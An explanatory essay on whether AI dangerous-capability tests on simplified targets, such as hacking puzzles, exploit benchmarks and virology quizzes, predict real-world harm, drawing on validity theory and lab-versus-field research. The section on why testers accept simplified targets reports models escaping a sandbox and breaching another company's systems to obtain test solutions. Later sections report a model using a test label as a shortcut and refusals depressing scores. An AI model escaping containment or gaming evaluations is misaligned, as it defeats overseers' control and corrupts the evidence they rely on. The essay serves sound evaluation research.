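# Do dangerous capability tests on simplified targets predict what AI can do in the real world?

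## What are simplified-target tests, and what is decided on their results?

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it unaided. Many concern hacking or biological and chemical weapons. Developers run the tests before they release a model, and government institutes and specialist firms run their own. Testing a model on a real hospital's network would be irresponsible, so the tests mostly use simplified targets. These are stand-ins for real systems, made smaller, cleaner or less defended so that testers can work safely and a program can score the result. A model that does well against a stand-in may or may not do well against the real system. This uncertainty matters because companies and governments now rely partly on the results when they decide who gets access to a model, and under what restrictions.

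### One task, from setup to score

ExploitGym is a public benchmark of 869 hacking tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's Astra model, describes how each task works. It starts from a real, documented vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a program that someone could abuse. The testers give the model the program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must then write an exploit, which is working code that abuses the flaw. This can take much more than triggering the flaw, since an input that only crashes a program gives an attacker very little.

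The model works as an agent, running commands and using the results to decide what to try next, until it succeeds or reaches its limit on text. Once it has an exploit, it runs the exploit against a restricted remote machine that holds the flag, a hidden string. The test generates a new flag each time, so the model can't have seen it in training. If the agent takes control of the target and submits the correct flag, a second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. The task counts as solved only if the attempt passes this check, and a nearly finished exploit scores zero.

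This task doesn't require a zero-day, which is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so it doesn't test the separate skill of finding one.

The final score is the share of tasks solved. It depends on both the model and elicitation, which means the tools, prompts, budget and number of attempts that the testers allow. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because a longer run or better tools might bring out more capability.

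A model is more likely to solve a task at least once if it gets more attempts. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 30% success rate on one try becomes 76% over four. Real attempts on the same task are rarely independent, because a model that lacks the key idea will probably lack it every time, so testers count successes directly. When the security lab Irregular tested Astra on ten long attack scenarios, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can rehearse in private until one attempt succeeds, and the average is more relevant to an intruder on a monitored network, who may get only one try.

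### The main kinds of simplified target

ExploitGym's flag comes from capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, which are hacking puzzles. The setter plants a weakness, and the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, grades its CTFs by difficulty and averages each model's results over several runs. It cautions that even the expert-level puzzles "only test specific skills in isolation".

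In other tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the model must reproduce an attack on a historical flaw instead of a planted one. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit at 16 checkpoints, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model that passed eight checkpoints and then stalled would get half marks for that flaw, while similar progress on ExploitGym would get nothing.

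V8 is an interpreter in the broad sense, meaning a program that runs other programs' code. Small interpreters are also convenient targets because a tester can run one alone, without the browser or operating system that would normally surround it. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench includes five of them. In its own systems, OpenAI surrounds such interpreters with containers and hardened virtual machines, so breaking one breaks only the first layer.

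Practice networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can chain many steps. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks. It gives the model initial access and counts how many of ten attempts reach the end.

In biology the simplified target is usually a written question. OpenAI uses one set of 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. For each question, the model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, and it gets no credit if it makes a mistake. For another set, scientists wrote down procedures from their own laboratories and then introduced realistic errors for the model to diagnose. In some newer tests, the model must predict the results of real but unpublished experiments, such as how small changes to a human protein affect its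 function. The tests closest to practice are trials in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without, and the difference between the two groups' results is called uplift.

### Why testers accept the simplification

Safety is the obvious reason to test on simplified targets, as an incident in July 2026 illustrated. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet, and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain test solutions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies the evaluation as ExploitGym. OpenAI tested Astra, which was not involved in the incident, on a version of the benchmark that stays offline throughout.

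Automated tests also take fewer resources than human trials. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls human trials so demanding that developers may be unable to run them for every model. Most of the scoring in automated tests is done by checking for a flag or using an answer key, which doesn't require an expert. Developers can also give the next model the same tasks and see what has changed. This works until the test reaches saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has retired its internal CTFs for that reason.

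### What rests on the scores

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name capabilities in advance and tie precautions to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

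The framework describes its automated tests as measures of "proxies" and gives each test an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. For the virology questions, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results, can order deeper studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

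OpenAI has used CTF scores directly in this planning. In three months of 2025, its models' success rate on one CTF exercise rose from 27% to 76%. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company cited this rise when it said it was preparing as though each new model could reach High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, on preliminary evidence, the company could not rule out Critical, the level above High, for its model Astra. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and released Astra with added safeguards two days later. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

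Anthropic commits itself less firmly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds but says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them. Anthropic's release decisions still depend on assessed capability. In June 2026 it released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had its biology and hacking abilities blocked, while Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners. Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so two competing companies now rely on some of the same simplified targets.

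Governments have built on these practices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the company frameworks. A US executive order published in June (Federal Register, 2026) requires a classified benchmarking process for AI hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to determine which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order also asks developers of these models to give the government 30 days' early access. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that early access is voluntary, while the benchmarking is mandatory.

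### From the task to the claim

OpenAI's definition of Critical covers abilities well beyond what a simplified-target test measures. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

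ExploitGym tests almost none of that. It gives the model the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find a zero-day, and it tests the model on one program at a time. ExploitBench keeps much of V8's ordinary hardening, but OpenAI notes that the setup is not a production browser. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says current tests reach "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals" and are far from showing that a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

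OpenAI based the Astra decision on more than benchmarks. Its experts also tested the model on a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but offering no ideas, and Astra found new flaws in both and built working exploits. This is much better evidence for "zero-day" and "without human intervention" than any score on known flaws. "Many" is harder to support. Irregular saw Astra succeed against real browsers, phones and cloud databases, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The designation may well be right, but it depends on an inference from a handful of systems.

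That inference is a chain with four links. With ExploitGym as the example, they are:

1. The score: the model solved a certain share of the tasks.
2. Ability on similar tasks: it could exploit other known flaws of the same kind, including ones it has never met.
3. Ability against real targets: it could break into systems that people use and defend.
4. Harm in the world: someone, or the model itself, would do so and cause serious damage.

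Each step down the list needs its own evidence. Test theorists would call a step valid if that evidence supports the conclusion.

A score can mislead even about similar tasks. In one ExploitBench run, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw from the public record and used that to break in. OpenAI suspects that such memories inflated Astra's perfect result. In a protein-binding test, early versions of a model used a label in the test software containing "single_true" to work out how many answers were correct. Scores can also understate a model's ability, for example when a model trained to refuse dangerous requests declines a question it could have answered.

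Similar tasks differ from real targets in whatever the testers removed, which in AISI's ranges includes the defenders and the work of getting in. Ability against a real target also isn't the same as harm. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder, where the money, expertise, equipment and access they already have are rungs, and a gate marks the height at which a given harm becomes feasible. A model may add rungs without bringing the actor to the gate. For example, it can advise on an experiment but can't supply the materials. The gap between ability and harm is narrower in hacking, because the whole operation can take place online.

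### Two ways to be wrong

Tests can produce a false alarm, which suggests a danger the model does not pose, or false reassurance, which makes a dangerous model look harmless. In its framework, OpenAI aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few errors of either kind. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, and recall is the share of capable models that the tests flag. For any given test, lowering the threshold for flagging a model tends to raise recall but lower precision.

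How testers score refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. It had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI prefers this conservative reading and treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but acknowledges that laboratory trials may overturn that judgment.

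This kind of caution hinders people doing legitimate work. Fable 5 passed certain biology and security requests to a weaker model, and an Anthropic executive acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that this would affect some legitimate scientific and defensive work. OpenAI warned of similar problems with Astra. If a restricted model could have helped defenders find and fix security flaws, a false alarm leaves those flaws open for longer.

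When a test misses a dangerous capability, the model goes into use without the safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum considers this worse than extra testing, which is surely right, but extra testing is the mildest consequence of a false alarm. A false alarm can also keep a useful tool from defenders, and then the two errors are closer in harm. In many cases the missed capability is still worse because it is harder to undo. A company can loosen restrictions that prove unnecessary, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make it run) for anyone to download.

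OpenAI's procedure also makes a score that overstates a model's capability more likely to be checked than one that understates it. A score above the threshold leads to safeguards or a closer look. If all the automated scores fall below their thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can still order a deeper study, but it has little reason to when scores are low.

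## What would make such a test valid?

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. One of them is a small web shop with a single planted flaw and a flag that only the shop's administrator should be able to read. The score is much stronger evidence that the model would do well on new challenges from the same designers than that it could break into a bank.

Test theorists are wary of calling a test valid in itself. In 1995 the psychologist Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to what people take the scores to mean and the actions they base on them, and is "not a property of the test or assessment as such". The theory grew out of attempts to measure things nobody can observe directly, like intelligence and anxiety. A model's hacking ability can't be observed directly either.

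### What to check a score against

The most direct check of validity is to compare a test's scores with the outcome the tester cares about, which psychologists call the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks only because the scores may predict something that matters to the employer. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a criterion measured later. When the tester measures both at about the same time, perhaps to see whether a cheap test can replace an expensive one, the test's validity is called concurrent.

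A study of whether CTFs predict real-world ability would record the scores of several models, later measure how well each one did against real targets, and compute the correlation. Measuring real-world success is difficult because safety rules out most trials on real targets. Even with a good measure, the correlation could overstate the test's validity. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so CTF scores would probably correlate with both success against real software and unrelated skills such as French grammar. Comparing models with similar general ability but different CTF scores would be more informative.

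To establish content validity, the tester defines all the tasks that matter and samples from them systematically, without needing an outside criterion to compare scores against. If those tasks involve flaws in real software, capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles are a poor sample, because setters choose ones that someone can solve in a reasonable time and a program can score. ExploitGym comes closer because it uses documented software flaws, but these may differ from flaws that nobody has found yet.

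When neither a criterion nor a universe of tasks is fully adequate, the tester has to ask what the score reflects. Cronbach and Meehl call the supposed attribute behind the scores a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. In further studies, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate somewhat with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

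The same method works for the web-shop puzzle. A high score might reflect hacking ability or contamination, meaning that the model saw the solutions, or close variants of them, in training. If it reflects ability, the model should do about as well on unpublished puzzles, and professional penetration testers should outscore computer science students on the same set. If the model's score falls sharply on the unpublished puzzles, contamination is the better explanation.

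Cronbach and Meehl argue that tests need constructs, even though reporting only measured correlations would be simpler, because people who use tests in practice have to make predictions about new situations, for which nobody has measured a correlation. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to make such predictions whenever it judges a new model. Cronbach and Meehl also warn against trusting a criterion just because someone has called it one. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and a simple test might measure rigidity just as well. A practice network can also be a poor criterion, since looking more real than a puzzle doesn't make it a better measure of what a model could do to a company.

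### Missing part of the ability, or rewarding something else

Messick describes two main threats to construct validity and says both are present in every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test omits important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The web-shop puzzle omits choosing a target and staying unnoticed, among much else. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores depend on something besides that ability.

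Irrelevant features can make a test too hard. A chemistry exam written in difficult prose underestimates students who know chemistry but read poorly. A CTF underestimates a model if the testers' tools keep crashing or the model refuses to try. Irrelevant features can also make a test too easy, by leaking clues or using familiar material. The "single_true" label that helped a model through the protein-binding test was one such clue. CTFs contain a subtler one, because the solver knows from the format that the shop has an exploitable flaw, while an attacker looking at a real shop can't be sure of that.

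Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the claim. Messick notes that reading skill contaminates a test of subject knowledge but is relevant if the tester wants to predict performance in a job that requires reading. Similarly, Astra's use of a remembered V8 flaw in ExploitBench spoils the score as a measure of whether Astra could exploit the flaw it was given. But criminals also use old, published flaws against people who haven't updated their software, so a tester forecasting that kind of crime would want the score to partly reflect how well Astra remembers such flaws.

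Repeating the test doesn't remove either problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss part of the ability it is meant to measure. Ten runs of the web-shop puzzle would show how much luck affects the result, but none would test how the AI performs when someone is monitoring the shop.

### Spelling out the argument

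The ideas so far produce a long list of evidence that a tester could collect, and no way to decide what to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, a report for the American College Testing Program, makes this complaint about the whole literature on validity. Kane's remedy is to tie the evidence to the details of the interpretation. The tester first writes down every claim that leads from the performance to the conclusion, and then checks each claim. For a decision to restrict a model because of its CTF scores, the argument might look like this:

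| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From attempts to a score | A captured flag means that the model exploited the intended flaw | A review of the model's actions in solved and failed attempts |
| From the score to similar puzzles | The puzzles are a fair sample of their kind | Results on new, unpublished puzzles |
| From puzzles to real software | Real targets demand the skills that the puzzles demand | Supervised trials of the same models on real software |
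| From ability to the decision | Restricting the model prevents more harm than it causes | Studies of likely users and of the other tools they have |

The evidence gets harder to gather from top to bottom. A developer can review attempts in an afternoon with another model's help, but trials on real software need experts and legal permission. Gathering more evidence for the top rows is tempting but doesn't help much, because a good answer in one row can't make up for a bad one in another. For example, perfect scoring of a thousand puzzles doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the third row.

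*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to AI. It distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be measured directly, from claims about a construct, which can't. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, one could infer that it will also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. That is a claim about a criterion, and it is easy to check. Inferring that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much bigger leap, because expert reasoning includes abilities that the Olympiad doesn't test. Salaudeen and colleagues require more evidence the wider the gap between the measurement and the claim. They also object to discarding a benchmark because it fails to support the most ambitious claim, since it may still support a modest one. For example, a CTF score that reveals little about attacks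 on banks could still show that a model has improved since the last release on challenges involving one kind of flaw.

The rule that wider gaps need more evidence is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much is enough, and governments have to decide anyway. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which names benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. They warn that the classification could create a false sense of security if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

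Benchmark designers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The most important comparison for a simplified target is with a more realistic setting, and 31.2% of the papers made one.

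The 53.4% figure is probably too high, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat inconsistent. When two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Companies and government institutes run different tests for dangerous capabilities, which may do better or worse than academic benchmarks. Still, there is no reason to assume that a widely used benchmark has had a proper validity check.

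### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Testers need different evidence to interpret a failure than a success. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if any model capable of the dangerous task could also pass the proxy, meaning that success on the proxy is necessary for the task. Success is alarming only if nearly every model that passes could also do the dangerous task, meaning that success is close to sufficient. In the terms of OpenAI's framework, a strictly necessary proxy has perfect recall and a strictly sufficient one has perfect precision.

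Passing an easy capture-the-flag (CTF) test may be close to necessary for breaking into networks through software flaws, since a model that can't exploit an obvious flaw in a mock online shop is unlikely to manage a subtle one in a bank's systems. But passing is far from sufficient. A model that produces a working exploit against a current browser without help can clearly attack some real software. A model that can't do this may still be dangerous, because attackers also get in with stolen passwords.

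In practice a proxy is necessary or sufficient only to a degree, and testers can use Bayes' rule to work out how far each result should move their estimate. Suppose they give a model a 20% chance of having the dangerous ability before testing. The pass rates below are invented.

| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
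| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy CTF | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Exploit against a current browser | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

Failing the easy CTF is reassuring because it lowers the estimate from 20% to 3%, but passing it raises the estimate only to 28%. Passing the browser test is alarming, but failing it lowers the estimate only to 13%. A developer who wants to rule out a danger should therefore use easy tests that a dangerous model is very unlikely to fail. Confirming a danger requires hard tests that a harmless model is very unlikely to pass. Once every new model passes the easy CTF, the test can no longer provide reassurance, and a pass is only weak evidence of danger.

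For a failure to be reassuring, the model must also have lacked the capability being tested. If it refused, ran out of budget or had poor tools, the low score means little, even if the proxy measures a skill that the real task requires. This is another case of Messick's irrelevant difficulty, and elicitation therefore matters most when the developer hopes to conclude that a model is safe.

Another problem is that other people can supply what the model lacks. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, discuss a match that starts a forest fire. The match isn't necessary, since lightning can also start a fire, and it isn't sufficient, since the fire needs oxygen and dry leaves. But where those are already present, adding a match can start the fire. Similarly, a model can make an attack possible when the attacker already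 has everything else the attack requires. Suppose a model fails every test of finding zero-days. That is reassuring if the danger is a model acting alone against fully updated systems. But a criminal who starts from a published flaw needs the model only to write the exploit, so it doesn't matter that the model can't find new flaws. Testers therefore have to specify the attacker and the attacker's resources before they can claim that a model must pass a proxy test to be dangerous.

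Testing each step of an attack separately has the same asymmetry. If every route to the harm requires one particular step, and the model can't do that step even with the help an attacker could get, the test rules out the danger. But success on every step separately doesn't show that the model can complete the whole attack. A model that completed each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time, with no retries and independent failures, would finish the whole attack only 19% of the time. With retries, it might do much better.

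### From the test's targets to other targets

A proxy may be sufficient for one kind of target and useless for another, so the tester needs to know which targets a result applies to. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, distinguish internal validity (whether a treatment made a difference in a particular experiment) from external validity (which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the result would hold for). In the web shop test, internal validity concerns whether the model broke in by its own efforts, and external validity concerns whether it could break into other shops.

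Shadish and colleagues treat failures of external validity as interactions, in which an effect depends on something that the experiment held fixed. They cite a programme for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but not in cities, perhaps because drugs were easier to get there. A CTF result could depend in the same way on:

- the target, if the model can attack web shops but not industrial controllers;
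- the elicitation, if the model needs a budget that few attackers have;
- the outcome, if the model can retrieve a flag but can't quietly copy a customer database;
- the setting, if the model succeeds only where nobody is watching.

The reason for a success can also change with the context. In a hypothetical example from Shadish and colleagues, a new insurance programme cuts costs at nonprofit hospitals by reducing the number of managers, but might cut costs at for-profit hospitals by reducing services to patients. Similarly, a model might solve the web-shop puzzle by recognising a standard type of puzzle, which would not help it in a large program that nobody designed as a puzzle.

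Campbell and Stanley hold that logic alone can't justify generalising beyond a sample, and that people do it by assuming they know the relevant laws. A researcher who works on iron bars knows from experience that weighing a bar doesn't change it, but that its orientation in a magnetic field might matter. Software testers know some laws of this kind too. The same version of a program, with the same settings, behaves nearly the same on a test machine as in a bank, so an exploit that works in the test will very probably work in the bank. Testers have no comparable law for what happens when a security team notices the attack.

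Campbell and Stanley advise making an experiment as similar to its application as possible without compromising its internal validity. They don't treat artificiality as a defect in itself, and note that physics and chemistry made great progress in unrepresentative laboratories because artificial conditions let researchers separate one variable from another. This is a reasonable argument for using CTFs to understand a model's abilities. If a model fails at a puzzle that needs a single skill, the testers know what it lacks, whereas a failure on a large practice network could have many causes. But forecasting what the model would do to a company still requires extrapolating from the CTF results.

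How precise the forecast must be depends on its use. Shadish and colleagues are usually content if an effect keeps the same direction across settings, even if its size varies, which is often reasonable in social policy. For AI tests, this standard would require only that models with better CTF scores also tend to do better against real targets. That is useful for comparing models, but it isn't enough to set a threshold, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how often an attack would succeed.

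### Reweighting the score

The size of an effect can sometimes be carried from one setting to another by arithmetic. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature mostly lists threats to generalisation and rarely gives the assumptions that would permit it. Researchers, they write, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the doctors can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. For a model attacking computer systems, the transport formula becomes:

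P*(success) = Σ_z P(success | z) P*(z)

Here z is the kind of target, such as weak or hardened. P(success | z) is the model's success rate on targets of kind z in the test, and P*(z) is the share of real-world targets that are of kind z. The formula multiplies these two numbers for each kind of target and adds up the results (Σ_z) to give P*(success), the model's predicted success rate in the real world.

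Suppose a model succeeds against 90% of weak targets and 10% of hardened ones. If 90% of the targets in the test are weak, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or 82%. If only 30% of real targets are weak, its predicted real-world success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%. The two rates differ only because the mix of targets is different.

The adjusted figure is uncertain because it relies on so few hardened targets. A test with 100 targets in these proportions contains only ten hardened ones, so the 10% rate comes from a single success. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. Since hardened targets make up 70% of the real world in this example, the prediction could range from 27% to 58%, even if the rate for weak targets is exactly right. A tester who plans to reweight should include plenty of the targets that are common in the world,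 even if models rarely beat them.

The formula also works only if the success rate for each kind of target is the same in the test as in the world. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is only a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles had recorded language skills instead of age. New Yorkers might be much older than Angelenos with the same skills, and so respond differently to the treatment. Testers would make the same mistake if they sorted targets by program size when most large programs in the test were unprotected and most large programs in the world were hardened. They couldn't detect the problem from the scores alone, and would have to know what makes a target hard to attack.

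The mix of targets can also depend on the model. In Pearl and Bareinboim's analysis, the simple formula holds only if the treatment leaves z unchanged. But attackers choose their victims, and an attacker whose model is good against weak systems will look for weak systems. If only 30% of all systems are weak but 80% of the chosen targets are, the success rate is 74%. P*(z) should therefore describe the systems that people would attack, and that mix is harder to estimate than the share of weak systems in the world.

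Reweighting doesn't help if the test leaves out a kind of target. AISI's practice networks, for example, have no defenders. Suppose that the world is 30% weak targets, 20% hardened but unwatched ones, and 50% defended ones, meaning hardened systems with a team that watches for intruders and responds. Let q be the model's unknown success rate against defended targets. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × q, or 0.29 + 0.5q. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the real success rate could be anything from 29% to 79%.

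The tester reweights each result by multiplying it by that type of target's share in the world divided by its share in the test. For hardened, unwatched targets, this weight is 0.2 ÷ 0.1, so each result counts double. The test included no defended targets, so there are no results to reweight, and the weight would be 0.5 ÷ 0, which is undefined. More runs of the same test would improve the estimates of the other two rates but give no information about q, the rate for defended targets.

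Assuming that defenders never make an attacker's job easier would narrow the range. In that case, q is at most 10%, the success rate on hardened targets without defenders, and the real success rate lies between 29% and 34%. The assumption is plausible, although security software sometimes has flaws of its own. Testing some defended targets would be better, because it requires no assumption about how much defenders help. If a model failed in all of twenty independent attempts on typical defended targets, q would be below about 14% at 95% confidence, and the real success rate would lie between 29% and 36%.

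## How well do laboratory results hold up in the field?

Psychologists and economists have often measured the same effect in a laboratory and in ordinary life, then compared the results. Whether a laboratory result holds up depends on what it is used for. Suppose three models solve 80%, 60% and 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, and later break into 20%, 12% and 5% of real targets. The puzzle scores predicted the models' ranking but not their success rates. If better tools raise every model's puzzle score and also raise success against real targets, the puzzles correctly predicted the direction of the tools' effect, even if the gain against real targets is much smaller.

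Laboratory results can be used to compare two models if the models' ranking stays the same in the field. A release threshold depends on the size of the result, so the size has to hold up as well. Most published comparisons of laboratory and field results establish only whether the ranking holds or only whether the size does.

### Psychology

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) examined the common complaint that laboratory findings are trivial. They searched for meta-analyses, which pool many studies of one question, that reported laboratory and field results separately, and found 38 pairs of effects on topics such as aggression, leadership and memory. They expressed each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, groups that average 6 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2, differ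 by a d of 0.5. The laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73. Anderson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had been discovering truths in the laboratory.

Individual pairs could still differ a lot:

| Effect | Laboratory (d) | Field (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Media violence on aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Working in a group on slacking off | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Aggressive personality on aggression | 0.49 | 0.93 |
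| Flattery and similar tactics on evaluations | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Sex difference in helping | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The first two effects were in the same direction in the field but roughly half as large. The third nearly doubled. Anderson and colleagues suggest that personality might matter more in the field because laboratory subjects are often students, who differ less from one another than the public does. The last two effects reversed, so the sex that helped more in the laboratory helped less in the field.

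Laboratory and field effects can be highly correlated even when they differ in size or direction, because correlation measures only whether larger laboratory effects go with larger field effects. For example, if three effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the laboratory became 0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the field, the correlation would be 1, even though the first effect shrank, the second vanished and the third reversed.

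Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses, enough to compare subfields and count the reversals. Mitchell measured effects as correlations, which range from −1 to 1, and called laboratory effects small up to 0.20 and large above 0.40. The figures below leave out one extreme pair.

| Group of effects | Laboratory–field correlation | Effects that changed sign |
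| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.71 | 14% (30 of 215) |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 0.89 | 3% (2 of 71) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% (21 of 80) |
| Personality psychology | 0.83 | 5% (1 of 22) |
| Small laboratory effects | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 0.83 | 3% |

The overall correlation is close to the one from 1999, but it depends heavily on industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work. Without that subfield it drops to 0.55. An average across laboratory research is little help in judging whether a finding about prejudice will generalise, because it partly reflects the success of unrelated work such as studies on personnel training. Likewise, the success of hacking puzzles would be little help in judging a virology quiz.

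Small laboratory effects reversed most often in the field. Some of those reversals are probably noise, since an effect near zero can change sign by chance. Either way, a two-point lead on a set of puzzles is not a reliable sign that one model will also beat another against real targets, but a forty-point lead is much more likely to hold.

Laboratory results predicted the size of individual field effects poorly. In Mitchell's data, the mean difference between laboratory and field effects was only 0.01, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect of 0.17. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared another collection of 203 pairs of work-related effects and found that the average fell from 0.25 in the laboratory to 0.14 in the field.

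The extreme pair that Mitchell left out came from research on how physical distance affects the boundaries of real and imaginary groups. Putting it back lowers the overall correlation from 0.71 to 0.64, and the correlation within social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29. If one pair in 81 can change a correlation that much, a correlation computed from eight or ten AI models needs very wide error bars.

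The correlation is probably lower than 0.7 for brand-new laboratory findings. A topic gets a meta-analysis only after many researchers have studied it, and Anderson and colleagues point out that researchers tend to stay with topics where the theory and methods work. Mitchell complains that psychologists cite the 1999 result to reassure readers about new findings.

### Economics

Economists have argued about this more fiercely, partly because they disagreed about what would count as success. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) focused on games that economists use to measure generosity and trust. In one of these games, the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. Players often give away a lot, and some economists took this as a sign that people are similarly generous in real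 markets.

Levitt and List doubted it, and wrote down a model of why. A person chooses an action to maximise

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where a is the action, v the stakes, n the strength of the social norm against the action, and s how closely other people are watching. W is the value of the money, and M is the moral cost or benefit. In a laboratory s is high, because the players know that an experimenter is recording their choices, and v is usually low. Both make the moral term count for more. The model therefore predicts which way the laboratory will err, namely towards too much generosity.

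Some experiments support this. In one that Levitt and List describe, 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions. When the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Later data from other researchers cast some doubt on this result. In another study, raising the stakes from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20%, though raising them from $10 to $40 made no visible difference in a third.

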